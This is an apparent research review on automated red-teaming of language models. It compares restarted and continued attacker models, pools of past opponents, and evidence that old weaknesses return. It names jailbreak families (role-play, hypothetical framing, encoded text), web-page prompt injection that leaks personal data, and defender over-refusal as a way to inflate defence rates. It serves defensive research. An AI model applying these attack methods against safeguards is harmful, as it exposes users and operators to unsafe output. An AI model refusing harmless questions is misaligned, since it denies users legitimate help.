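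- 0.07% is the share of GFlowNet prompts that succeeded against a defender trained on Active Attacks' prompts.

The 400-fold ratio therefore measures how one-sided the coverage is, not how much more successful Active Attacks is against the same defender. Both numbers also come from the smallest of the four defenders, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Averaged over all four, they are about 28% and 0.24%, a ratio of a little over 100.

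Even that ratio is hard to interpret, because its denominator is near zero and so it is very sensitive to chance. If each test used 1,024 prompts, 0.07% would be about two successes across all three seeds, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 26 points between seeds. It's safer to say that more than a quarter of Active Attacks' prompts got past the GFlowNet-trained defenders, while almost none of the GFlowNet prompts got past the defenders trained with Active Attacks.

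Yun and colleagues also used the prompts from attackers trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter defender to fine-tune nine other models of up to 70 billion parameters. Those models withstood between 97% and 99% of the test attacks. When fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts instead, they withstood between 56% and almost 100%, and on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the GFlowNet prompts worked just as well.

Other measurements suggest that the attacks are broader. Yun and colleagues sorted prompts into eleven categories of harm and effectively calculated the chance that two random prompts fall into different categories. That chance rose with each round until it levelled off after about five. Their examples from Active Attacks cover six categories, while those from each older method cover only one. The calculation is flawed because it counts failed prompts as a twelfth category, so an attacker can look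 more varied by failing more often.

High defence rates can also hide over-refusal. The retrained Qwen defender lost no more than 1.5 points on any of six general benchmarks, but none of them tests whether it still answers harmless questions that resemble attacks. Some of the "attacks" are close to ordinary questions, such as one about medical treatment that the classifier filed under specialised advice. A defender could achieve a high defence rate by refusing such questions from everyone.

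### How much of this comes from the restart

Unlike the plain GFlowNet, Active Attacks retrains the defender during the attacker's training, resets the attacker's weights, and empties the replay buffer. All three happen together, and the results don't show how much each one contributes.

Yun and colleagues' explanation rests mainly on the first change. Retraining the defender lowers the reward for familiar attacks, which pushes the attacker towards unfamiliar ones. This pressure would also apply to a continued attacker. The restart matters only if a continued attacker is too fixed in its existing attacks to adapt, or adapts more slowly than a fresh one learns.

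The obvious test is to keep the attacker's weights while still retraining the defender and emptying the buffer on the same schedule. Any difference from Active Attacks would then come from resetting the attacker. The October 2025 version of the paper has no such run, and Yun and colleagues don't mention one in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, which repeats the same headline figures.

A second useful test would be to restart the attacker five times against a defender that never changes. Separate training runs can settle on different attacks by chance, so pooling the attacks from five runs might produce a broader dataset even without retraining the defender. The large differences between seeds in the results make this plausible. If the test confirmed it, the benefit would come from having several attackers, and developers could train them in parallel.

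The buffer is probably not the main cause. Yun and colleagues also added their scheme to REINFORCE and PPO, and both times the attacks got better at getting past defenders trained on the original method's prompts. Those methods normally learn from fresh prompts and have no replay buffer to empty. The retrained defender and the reset weights remain possible causes.

Tava provides some indirect evidence about continuing the attacker, though in a different system. Retraining the defender delayed the narrowing of the attacker's output but did not prevent it. This suggests that a changing defender may not be enough on its own to keep the attacker's output varied. However, none of the runs restarted the attacker, so they can't show that a reset would have helped.

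Another possibility is that the GFlowNet baseline performed badly for technical reasons. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace its collapse to the quantity $Z$ in the formula above. $Z$ is a sum over every possible prompt, so nobody can calculate it, and the usual training method has to learn an estimate. The loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

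A bad estimate of $Z$ makes every prompt look too likely or too unlikely, and the resulting updates can push the attacker onto a small set of attacks. Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

If one prompt earns twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often. $Z$ is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since those differences may be noise. They give no reward to prompts that contain very improbable words, because such prompts are often gibberish. Against a defender that stayed frozen throughout, their attacker found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the GFlowNet baseline, and succeeded 92% of the time.

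So an attacker can become much more varied without a restart or a changing defender. This weakens the evidence for restarts from Active Attacks, because some of its gain may come from giving an unstable training method four fresh starts. But it doesn't show that restarts are unnecessary, since the two papers measure variety differently and an attacker with more stable training could still get stuck after the defender changes.

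The problem with $Z$ may be a separate reason to restart a GFlowNet attacker. When the defender learns to refuse many prompts, their rewards fall, and so does the true value of $Z$. A continued attacker would start the next round with an estimate of $Z$ that fits the old defender. But this would only be an argument for resetting $Z$, which the pairwise method doesn't need.

### Short prompts and small models

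The attackers in Active Attacks write prompts of at most 20 tokens, about one short sentence. Most of these attackers have 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest has 3 billion. The short prompts and small models probably favour restarting. A one-sentence prompt leaves little room for strategy, so a fresh attacker can find a new kind of attack by trying many prompts, and it loses little by starting without what the previous attacker learned.

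More recent attackers have much more to learn. GPT-Red, the OpenAI attacker that Wallace and colleagues describe, can run terminal commands and test draft attacks on the defender before it submits a final one. In some settings it builds up an attack over several turns of conversation. Its skill includes deciding what to test and how to use a failed attempt, and repeating that training every round could be expensive. But GPT-Red also starts from a far more capable model, which may already be able to do much of this before any attack training. A restart loses what attack training added to the base model, and that may be less when the base model is strong.

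### Restarting from a different model

All five attackers in Active Attacks start from the same warm-up model, and the training penalises them for drifting from it. If that model almost never writes a certain kind of attack, all five attackers may miss it. Developers can get around this by restarting from a different model. They can't reuse the old LoRA adapter, because it fits only the model they trained it on, but they can fine-tune the new model on the dataset of successful prompts.

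A more capable model is also likely to be a better attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs. They fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals, then had them use two existing attack methods, PAIR and Crescendo, which works towards a harmful request over several turns. The attackers had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful behaviours. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

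For any one target, the important quantity was the difference in capability. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap between attacker $a$ and target $t$ as

$$\delta = \log\frac{m_a}{1-m_a} - \log\frac{m_t}{1-m_t}$$

where $m$ is a model's score on MMLU-Pro as a fraction. The gap is zero when the scores are equal. An attacker that scores 50% has a gap of about −1.4 to a target that scores 80%. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve: it is high while the attacker is at least as capable as the target, and falls quickly once the target pulls ahead.

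This argument for switching is good when the defender also moves to a new base model. An attacker tied to an old model would fall behind, and more experience might not make up for it. The argument is weaker when developers keep retraining the same defender. Safety training hardly changed the general abilities of Yun and colleagues' defender, so the gap would stay about the same from round to round. Switching to a better attacker when one becomes available would still help, but the disadvantage of waiting would not grow.

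The curve may also fit hardened defenders poorly. The exceptions were early Llama models, which were much harder to attack than expected from their general ability. Panfilov and colleagues take one of them, Llama-3-8B, as a sign that heavy safety tuning can protect a model against stronger attackers. A defender that has been through several red-team rounds has had that kind of tuning.

These results are also hard to apply to trained attackers, because the models in the study followed written instructions and learned nothing from one behaviour to the next. Attacker training can overcome a large difference in ability, as it did when Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to attack GPT-4.1. A well-trained attacker built on an old model might therefore beat an untrained attacker built on a new one, at least until the new one has had some training.

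Choosing the new model by its overall benchmark score may not be ideal. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with those on the science and mathematics parts. They suggest that persuasion and manipulation matter more than technical knowledge for this kind of attack.

In one small test, Yun and colleagues replaced the attacker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with Llama-3.2-3B. The share of successful prompts rose from 87% to 97%, but the average distance between prompts fell from 0.78 to 0.65. The test used only three seeds, so the fall in variety could be due to chance. Still, a developer who restarts to find new weaknesses should check that the stronger model finds different ones, and doesn't just succeed more often with the attacks already in the dataset.

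## The case for keeping past attackers and replaying past defenders

Developers usually train the attacker against only the newest defender, whether they continue the attacker or restart it. In each iteration of *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a system for making AI agents safer, the current attacker writes tasks and the current defender attempts them. The argument for keeping past attackers and defenders is that such a loop can cycle through the same attacks and defenses. Nothing in it checks whether the defender still resists older attacks, or whether the attacker can still write them.

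### How a loop goes in circles

Suppose a defender is vulnerable to three attack families: role-play, hypothetical framing and encoded text. It can hold only two patches at a time, so a third replaces the oldest. In each round, the attacker settles on one family that works, and the developers then patch it.

| Round | Attack that works | Patches after retraining | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | Role-play | Hypothetical framing, encoded text |
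| 2 | Hypothetical framing | Role-play, hypothetical framing | Encoded text |
| 3 | Encoded text | Hypothetical framing, encoded text | Role-play |
| 4 | Role-play | Encoded text, role-play | Hypothetical framing |
| 5 | Hypothetical framing | Role-play, hypothetical framing | Encoded text |
| 6 | Encoded text | Hypothetical framing, encoded text | Role-play |

After round 6, the defender has the same two patches as after round 3. Every retraining blocked the attack in use at the time, so developers who tested only the newest attack would count six successes in a row.

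Restarting the attacker doesn't break the cycle. From round 3 on, only one attack family works at a time, and a fresh attacker that searches for long enough will find it. A continued attacker has to return in round 4 to role-play, which it last used in round 1. The cycle continues if it still can, but if it has lost the skill, its success rate falls to zero and the loop seems to have finished, even though role-play would still work against the defender.

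Running a saved copy of the round-1 attacker at the end of round 3 would reveal the problem, because its role-play attacks would work again. Saved defenders take longer to become useful. Encoded text works on the original defender and on the copies from rounds 1 and 2, so an attacker could beat all of them with that family alone. By the end of round 5, the pool includes three defenders that are each vulnerable to a different family, so an attacker has to stay able to use all three families to beat them all.

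The two-patch limit could represent either of two problems. The defender might lack the capacity for a third patch, in which case no choice of opponents will close all three weaknesses. Or it might lose a patch only because no attack in later rounds tests it, in which case training against all the saved attackers should fix the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the second problem in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. Their defender might learn to block the attacker's current pattern but forget how to block an earlier one, and have to relearn that defence if the attacker goes back to the earlier pattern.

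### Choosing opponents from a pool

Fictitious play, an old remedy for cycling, trains each side equally often against all of the other side's past versions instead of only the latest. If a defender trains equally often against the attackers from rounds 1, 2 and 3, training does not favor dropping its role-play patch over either of its other two patches.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a more general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a player's way of playing, here a trained model, and an oracle is a new policy trained to do well against a given set of opponents. Applied to red-teaming, the method works like this:

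1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Run every saved attacker against every saved defender, and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to give each saved model a probability. These probabilities form a mixture for each side.
4. Train a new attacker against defenders drawn from the defenders' mixture, and a new defender against attackers drawn from the attackers' mixture.
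5. Add both to the pool, fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 3.

Developers can choose the rule for step 3, and several older methods are special cases. The table below lists the weights for $K$ saved opponents, from oldest to newest, with a final entry for the opponent still in training.

| Method | Weights | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | $(0, \dots, 0, 1, 0)$ | The newest saved one |
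| Independent reinforcement learning | $(0, \dots, 0, 0, 1)$ | The one that is learning at the same time |
| Fictitious play | $(1/K, \dots, 1/K, 0)$ | All saved ones, equally often |
| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium of the table | The saved ones that matter at equilibrium |

MART and Tava's loop are close to iterated best response, and Self-RedTeam is close to independent reinforcement learning. Lanctot and colleagues found that independent learners can overfit to each other and so do worse against opponents they didn't train with.

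Of the two pool methods in the table, fictitious play gives a useless old opponent as much practice time as a dangerous one. Double oracle can give an opponent zero weight, which may leave the new policy unprepared for situations that only that opponent creates. Lanctot and colleagues compromise by giving every saved policy a small minimum probability. In a red team, the attacker would then still occasionally practice against an old defender, even when that defender no longer seems to matter.

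In two-player zero-sum games, the theory guarantees that the average of the policies in fictitious play approaches an equilibrium, but the newest policy can keep cycling, which is a problem for anyone who wants to release a single model. The survey *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the final output of fictitious play as the average over the whole population, and that of independent reinforcement learning as only the last policy.

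In the three-family example, developers could save the defenders from rounds 3, 4 and 5 and pick one at random to answer each request. Any single attack would then work a third of the time, whereas the right attack always works against any one of those defenders alone. But someone who can keep trying would still get through after three attempts on average. A pool is more useful if it helps train one defender that has all the patches.

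PSRO allows either continuing or restarting, because step 4 works with any starting weights. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a policy trained from scratch may have to relearn much of its basic behaviour in every repetition. To avoid this, they suggest training a fixed number of policies side by side. Each policy keeps its weights and trains against copies of the opponents at its own and lower levels, which it reloads from time to time. The drawback is that these copies are always slightly out of date. A red team built this way would have several continued attackers instead of a series of restarted ones.

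### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the program that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, used both continuing and restarting. The 2019 system trained a "league" of players that all started from a model trained to imitate human games. The developers never reset the main agents, which they wanted to make as strong as possible. These agents played against themselves and saved players from the whole league, with more games against the opponents they tended to lose to.

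The other players were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. A main exploiter trained against the main agents. When it won more than 70% of its games against them, or ran out of time, the developers saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation model. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league, and each had a one-in-four chance of being reset after the developers saved a copy of it.

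In red-teaming, the defender is most like a main agent and the attacker is most like an exploiter. This suggests continuing the defender, restarting the attacker, and keeping the saved attackers as permanent opponents. But the analogy is imperfect. An exploiter only had to find a strategy that beat the current main agents, and the rules of the game determined who won. In red-teaming, a judge model that makes mistakes decides whether an attack succeeded, and the attacker may take longer to regain the skill it loses in a reset.

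### The Red Teaming Game

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied PSRO to language models in a setting they call the Red Teaming Game. An attacker and a defender, each with 3 billion parameters, hold a conversation of three exchanges. The opening message comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the next two. A toxicity model scores every answer, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The attacker also earns a bonus for differing from the other attackers in the pool.

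Every new attacker starts from the same red-team model, which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned once on existing datasets. The method therefore combines a pool of saved attackers with a restart for each new one, much as AlphaStar did with its exploiters. The saved copy preserves an attacker's skills, while its successor has to learn for itself how to get past the current mixture of defenders.

To measure progress, they use exploitability, which is how much the two sides together could gain if each switched to its best reply:

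$$\mathrm{Expl}(\sigma) = \Big[\max_{\sigma_A'} U_A(\sigma_A', \sigma_D) - U_A(\sigma_A, \sigma_D)\Big] + \Big[\max_{\sigma_D'} U_D(\sigma_A, \sigma_D') - U_D(\sigma_A, \sigma_D)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_D$ are the mixtures of attackers and defenders, and $U_A$ and $U_D$ are the scores of the two sides. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium. In the three-family example, suppose the attacker uses each family a third of the time and the defender always leaves role-play open. The attacker wins a third of the time but could win every time by always using role-play, a gain of 2/3. The defender can't gain by switching, so the exploitability is 2/3.

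In the Red Teaming Game, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. This is encouraging, but the figures are estimates. Nobody can compute the best possible reply for a language model, so the estimates rely on the best reply that training finds. If that attacker is weak, the defenders look harder to exploit than they are.

The defenders improved against the fixed opening prompts, which drew harmful answers 52% of the time at first and 1% at the end. The final attacker also raised the success rate against the untrained defender from 40% to 70%, even though it started from the same model as every earlier attacker.

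Ma and colleagues compared the results with models that had trained against one fixed opponent. An attacker trained that way easily beat its fixed defender, with an average toxicity score of +10.0 (positive scores mean harmful answers), but scored −6.9 against a defender from the pool. Similarly, a defender trained against one fixed attacker held it to −9.7 but lost to an attacker from the pool, which scored +7.4. These comparisons favour training both sides, but they provide little evidence about the value of old opponents because they don't include a loop in which both sides learn and each meets only the other's newest version.

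The evidence for cycling is also indirect. Ma and colleagues report that the variance of the scores rose in the middle of training and then fell. They read this as a sign of non-transitivity, where, as in rock-paper-scissors, beating an opponent doesn't mean beating everyone that opponent beats. But variance can rise and fall for other reasons. A loop of saved models, each of which beats the next, would be more direct evidence. When Ma and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders, later attackers generally did better and later defenders were generally safer, which looks more like steady progress than cycling.

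### Half a pool

Wang and colleagues come closer to testing the pool itself. Their system, ARLAS, trains an agent to use web pages while an attacker hides instructions in them. The agent's prompt contains made-up personal details. The attacker wins if the agent leaks any of them, and the agent wins if it completes its task without a leak. Both models first learn by imitating larger ones, then carry their weights over from one iteration to the next.

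ARLAS uses its pool of attackers only to train the defender, which faces every attacker so far with equal probability. The attacker always trains against the newest defender, because Wang and colleagues want the attacker to find new attacks on the most robust version rather than repeat attacks that only work on weaker, older ones.

They also trained a version without the pool, in which the defender met only the newest attacker. On unseen web tasks, that defender was less robust against the final attackers from all the methods in the comparison. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark of tasks and attacks, agents based on Gemma 3 12B had the following results, averaged over three training runs.

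| Training | Attack success (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| ARLAS | 5.4 | 25.8 |
| ARLAS without the pool | 6.6 | 23.5 |
| SPAG | 5.4 | 26.2 |

Without the pool, training didn't make the agent any safer on AgentDojo, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a population of attackers is critical. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because SPAG (last row), an earlier self-play method that they adapted to the same task, has no pool either and did as well as ARLAS. Its training method differs in other ways, so something else can apparently make up for the missing opponents. All the differences in results are small, because the untrained agent already resisted about 94% of the attacks.

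ARLAS doesn't test the effect of training an attacker against old defenders. Old defenders could help when the newest one refuses nearly everything, because they would let some attacks through and give the attacker successes to build on. But the attacker might also spend its training on weaknesses that the developers closed long ago, or learn to rely on old attacks. Mixing in a small share of old defenders, and lowering it as the attacker starts to succeed against the newest one, might get some of the benefit with less of the risk.

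A pool of attackers can also be more varied than any attacker in it. Wang and colleagues found that attacks became more diverse during training, but they measured diversity across all the attacks from the first iteration up to the current one. That combined set could grow more diverse even if each attacker were as repetitive as the ones in Tava's runs, as long as different attackers repeated different attacks.

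### How much attackers forget

General research on language models gives some reason to expect modest forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on new tasks with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. Red-team attackers are mostly trained with reinforcement learning, so they may forget less than a model trained to imitate other people's prompts. But these experiments tested general abilities after training on a new task, while a red-team attacker trains for many rounds on one task against an opponent that changes.

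A more relevant test is to run later attackers against earlier defenders. Several teams have done so, and mostly the later attackers do better:

- In ARLAS, attack success against a given version of the agent rose as the attacker trained for longer, even though the attacker only ever trained against the newest version.
- Yu and colleagues found the same for every saved defender in DACE, which also continues its attacker.
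- Tava scored every attacker against the original defender as well. After twelve rounds, success on the first attempt was between 58 and 81 percentage points higher than for the untrained attacker.

In these three systems, continued attackers clearly did not lose the ability to beat old defenders. They could still have lost whole families of attacks, because an old defender is usually vulnerable to many of them. If an attacker gives up role-play for something better, it will succeed more often against the original defender, so the loss won't show in its success rate. Tava's attackers became more successful while their attacks on the same behaviour grew more alike.

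The clearest case of an attacker getting worse comes from Yu and colleagues, who compared their system with MAGIC, in which Wen and colleagues alternate between training a continued attacker and training a defender. They tested attackers from both systems on 600 harmful requests, using four models that neither system had trained against. Those models never changed, so any fall in success must come from the attacker. The table gives the percentage of attacks that worked.

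| Attacker | Four unfamiliar models (average) | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| MAGIC, 150 steps | 43.9 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| MAGIC, 300 steps | 14.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| DACE, 150 steps | 63.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| DACE, 300 steps | 67.7 | 16.3 | 5.3 |

Between steps 150 and 300, MAGIC's attacker lost about two-thirds of its success against the four unfamiliar models, and it ended up worse than an untrained attacker against each of them. It also succeeded less than half as often as the untrained attacker against MAGIC's own defender, so it had not made up for the loss by specialising in its own opponent.

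These results also help explain why MAGIC's attacker stopped making progress late in training, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign that the game was settling into an equilibrium. At least part of the slowdown came from the attacker no longer finding weaknesses that the defender still had. The untrained attacker and DACE's attacker both did better against the same defender, succeeding 10.5% and 16.3% of the time.

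DACE's attacker also kept its weights throughout but continued to improve, so this kind of decline isn't inevitable. Yu and colleagues credit the improvement to their reward, which encourages the attacker to use neglected combinations of risk category and attack style. But DACE also differs from MAGIC in its warm-up data and in replaying old attacks to the defender. The table gives no spread between training runs. The decline it reports is a strong warning about one attacker, but it doesn't show how often attackers decline.

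The table also doesn't show which attacks MAGIC's attacker stopped using. In its last 15 steps, the attacker used 46% of the 120 combinations that DACE counts, compared with 88% for DACE's own attacker. Without the same figure for MAGIC's early steps, we can't tell whether its attacker had abandoned the other combinations or never tried them. The attacker might also have drifted towards milder prompts that no longer asked for anything harmful.

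Tava's method for tracking attack families comes nearer to the right measurement. It assigns each successful attack to the closest of seven written descriptions, or to "other" if none is close enough, and tracks each family's share through training. A falling share shows that the attacker uses a family less, but the attacker might still be able to use it. To measure loss of the skill, developers could prompt each saved attacker for attacks from a named family and run them against a defender known to be vulnerable to that family. If later attackers failed where earlier ones succeeded, they would have lost the skill. No report on the systems described so far includes this test.

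### Storing attacks instead of attackers

If the developers have kept every successful attack, the attacker may not need to be able to reproduce any of them. The defender can train on the stored prompts, as it does with the lasting dataset in Active Attacks, while the attacker searches for new ones. DACE's results suggest that this works, at least over a single training run. When later defenders in DACE faced attackers from earlier rounds, none of those attackers succeeded more than 1.9% of the time.

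The main objection is that stored prompts have fixed wording. A defender may learn to refuse those prompts, or very similar ones, and still answer a new version of the same attack. An attacker that retains that type of attack can write new versions and adapt the attack to whatever the defender has learned.

DACE shows another way in which a store can lose its memory. If an attack has $s$ recorded successes and $f$ recorded failures, DACE estimates the chance that it still works as

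$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack enters with one success and no failures, so its estimate is 2/3. At the start of each round, both counts shrink by a tenth. DACE deletes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2. A new attack survives one refusal, but a second refusal in the next round brings its counts to 0.81 and 1.9 and its estimate down to 0.38, so DACE deletes it.

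This keeps the pool small and focused on current threats, but it also deletes the attacks that the defender has just learned to refuse, which would reveal a later relapse. The risk may be modest in practice, since DACE's final pool still held attacks in all 120 combinations. Developers who worry about it could train on a pruned pool and keep a complete archive for testing.

The archive is worth keeping only if old weaknesses sometimes return. In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) looked for returning weaknesses in four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Mitra used an evolutionary search to build an archive of attacks for each generation, keeping the best attack found for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra then replayed every archive against the other three generations.

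Safety improved unevenly across the four Gemma generations. The search succeeded on 59% of its attacks against Gemma 1, 46% against Gemma 2, 69% against Gemma 3 and 34% against Gemma 4. Cybercrime is the best example of a weakness that shrank and then returned, with success rates of 97%, 72%, 100% and 48% in the same order. The success rate for misinformation rose from 29% against Gemma 2 to 99% against Gemma 3, and was still 77% against Gemma 4.

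The figures for individual categories are uncertain. Mitra ran only three searches per model, and on Gemma 4 their success rates for cybercrime ranged from 3% to 92%. The judge was a small model, and its ratings of which answers were harmful often differed from a larger model's. But the overall rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 was statistically significant, and it also appeared when Mitra used plain harmful requests with no search.

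Moving to a new Gemma version is a bigger change than one round of safety training. The four models range from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, which Mitra suggests may have disrupted its safety training. The study therefore supports retesting old attacks whenever the defender moves to a new base model more than retesting them after every round. The average rates also can't show whether the same prompts worked on Gemma 1, failed on Gemma 2 and worked again on Gemma 3. That would require tracking individual prompts.

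Mitra's replays also show how much stored prompts can miss. Archives from the other generations succeeded 44–46% of the time on Gemma 3, while a fresh search reached 69%. On Gemma 4, the old archives succeeded 14–18% of the time, about half the rate of a fresh search. Developers who relied on the old archives would have noticed a problem in Gemma 3 but greatly underestimated the weaknesses left in Gemma 4.

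Some of that gap is unavoidable, because each archive contains the attacks that worked best on one model. Saved attackers could close part of the gap. Even without more training, an old attacker can write new prompts in the attack families it learned, so it tests the defender on more than the exact wordings in an archive. If those prompts fail, developers can briefly train a copy of the old attacker against the new defender. If the copy quickly starts succeeding again, that would show that the defender had learned to refuse the old wordings but still had the underlying weakness.

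## Whether a patched defender pushes a continued attacker to new attacks

Developers can use saved attackers and stored prompts to check whether an old weakness has come back, but they also need attacks that nobody has tried yet. Yun and colleagues argue that patching the defender forces the attacker to look for new ones, but they also reset the attacker after every patch, which would be unnecessary if the patch were enough by itself.

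### The best attacker after a patch

For a fixed defender, write $s(x)$ for the average judge score of prompt $x$. The attacker $p$ that maximises the KL-penalised objective from the first section is then

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\, e^{s(x')/\beta}$$

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for $s(x)$ and substitute the result into the objective. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

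$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The attacker can't change the first term. The second term is zero if $p$ equals $p^*$ and lowers the objective otherwise, so $p^*$ is the single best attacker. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the same exponential form holds when the model makes a sequence of decisions, as an attacker does in a multi-turn conversation.

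The formula depends only on the reference model, the current defender's scores and $\beta$, not on the attacker's starting weights or earlier defenders' scores. So if the reference model stays fixed, a continued attacker and a restarted one have the same optimum in every round. After a patch, that optimum moves away from the attacks that stopped working.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far it moves. Yun and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$, so every extra 10 percentage points of success multiplies an attack's share by $e$, or about 2.7. Suppose the reference model writes attacks from three families, A, B and C, in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. In round one, A succeeds 90% of the time and the other two 50%. The developers then patch the defender so that A succeeds 5% of the time, while B and C work as well as before.

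| Family | Share in reference model | Success in round one | Best attacker in round one | Success after patch | Best attacker in round two, reference fixed | Best attacker in round two, reference moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 99.2% | 5% | 2.5% | 58.6% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 50% | 65.0% | 27.6% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.3% | 50% | 32.5% | 13.8% |

With a fixed reference, A's share falls from 99.2% to 2.5%. In this example, Yun and colleagues are right that the patch forces the attacker to other attacks, at least if it trains to the optimum. The last column shows the result if the developers instead make the round-one attacker the new reference.

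This result also depends on how strong the patch is. If A's success rate had fallen only from 90% to 70%, A would still make up about 95% of the best attacker's prompts. Its share drops below half only when its success rate falls below about 42%. A patch can therefore make an attack noticeably less reliable without pushing the attacker, continued or restarted, to a new one.

### When the reference moves

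MTSA, the multi-turn loop, updates its reference model to the latest attacker every round. Merging the attacker's adapter into its weights may unintentionally have the same effect in other loops.

If the attacker reaches the optimum in every round, then after $k$ rounds the two arrangements give

$$\text{fixed:}\quad p_k(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{s_k(x)/\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{moved:}\quad p_k(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{(s_1(x) + s_2(x) + \dots + s_k(x))/\beta}$$

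where $p_0$ is the original reference and $s_k$ is the score against the defender in round $k$. With a moving reference, the scores from all the rounds add up in the exponent. A success against the first defender counts as much as a success against the newest one.

A keeps 58.6% of the prompts in the example because its success in round one still counts in its favour, even though the defender it worked on has since been patched. The attacker as a whole succeeds about 24% of the time against the patched defender, compared with 49% for the best attacker under a fixed reference.

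The effect grows with the number of rounds A worked before the patch. An attack family takes roughly as long to lose its share of the attacker's prompts as it took to gain it. If A had worked for three rounds before the patch, then with a moving reference it would still account for 98% of the prompts after two rounds against the patched defender and 34% after three.

Reinforcement learning researchers use this kind of accumulation on purpose in other settings. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) takes an algorithm that penalises each new policy for straying from the last one and improves it by directly estimating the average of all past action values. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) also describes KL-penalised policies as averaging uniformly over past value estimates. An average and a sum differ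 only by the number of rounds, so this is the same effect on a different scale. Averaging makes sense if the task stays the same and each estimate is noisy, because the errors tend to cancel. In red-teaming, the developers deliberately change the task, so the old scores describe a defender they have already replaced.

An attacker that still remembered A would help if a later patch made the defender vulnerable to A again, but saved attackers can check for that without using up the current attacker's prompts.

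### Why the starting weights still matter

Even with a fixed reference, the attacker has to reach the new optimum by training. In most loops it trains only on prompts it wrote itself, and its starting weights determine what those prompts are. The table shows the average contents of the first batch of 128 prompts after the patch, for an attacker that continues from the end of round one and for one that restarts from the reference model.

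| First batch after the patch | Continued attacker | Restarted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from A | 127 | 90 |
| Successes from A | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Prompts from B or C | 1 | 38 |
| Successes from B or C | 0.5 | 19 |

The restarted attacker gets about 19 examples of B or C working in a batch. The continued attacker gets one every other batch, and in 37% of batches it writes no prompt from either family. Most of its successes still come from A, simply because nearly all its prompts do.

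At these settings, this argument for restarting is mainly about speed. Yun and colleagues train for 1,000 steps between patches. Even if the continued attacker's mix of prompts never changed, it would write about 1,000 prompts from B or C in that time, half of them successful. As training made those families more common, the attacker would learn faster, and it would probably move away from A well before the next patch.

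However, the result is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the round-one attacker would produce a prompt from B or C only about once in 7,000 prompts, or once every 54 batches. It could easily go a whole round without learning that the alternatives work.

A fixed reference also helps the continued attacker move towards B. Each prompt contributes to the objective its score minus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the attacker to its probability under the reference model. At the start of round two, a prompt from B has a success rate of 0.50 and gains another 0.37 because the attacker is less likely to write it than the reference model is, for a total of 0.87. The total for a prompt from A is about 0.02. If the developers had moved the reference to the round-one attacker, these values would be 0.50 and 0.05, and the push towards B would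 be about half as strong. But the extra push works only on prompts that the attacker writes.

The example favors restarting because it assumes both attackers are equally good at using B and C. A real base model may write attacks from many families and fail with nearly all of them. A continued attacker might write few attacks from B but succeed with them more often, because it has learned how to phrase a request or keep the defender on topic. The advantage of a restart depends on how often the attacker writes successful prompts from other families, which is the share of its prompts from those families multiplied by its success rate with them.

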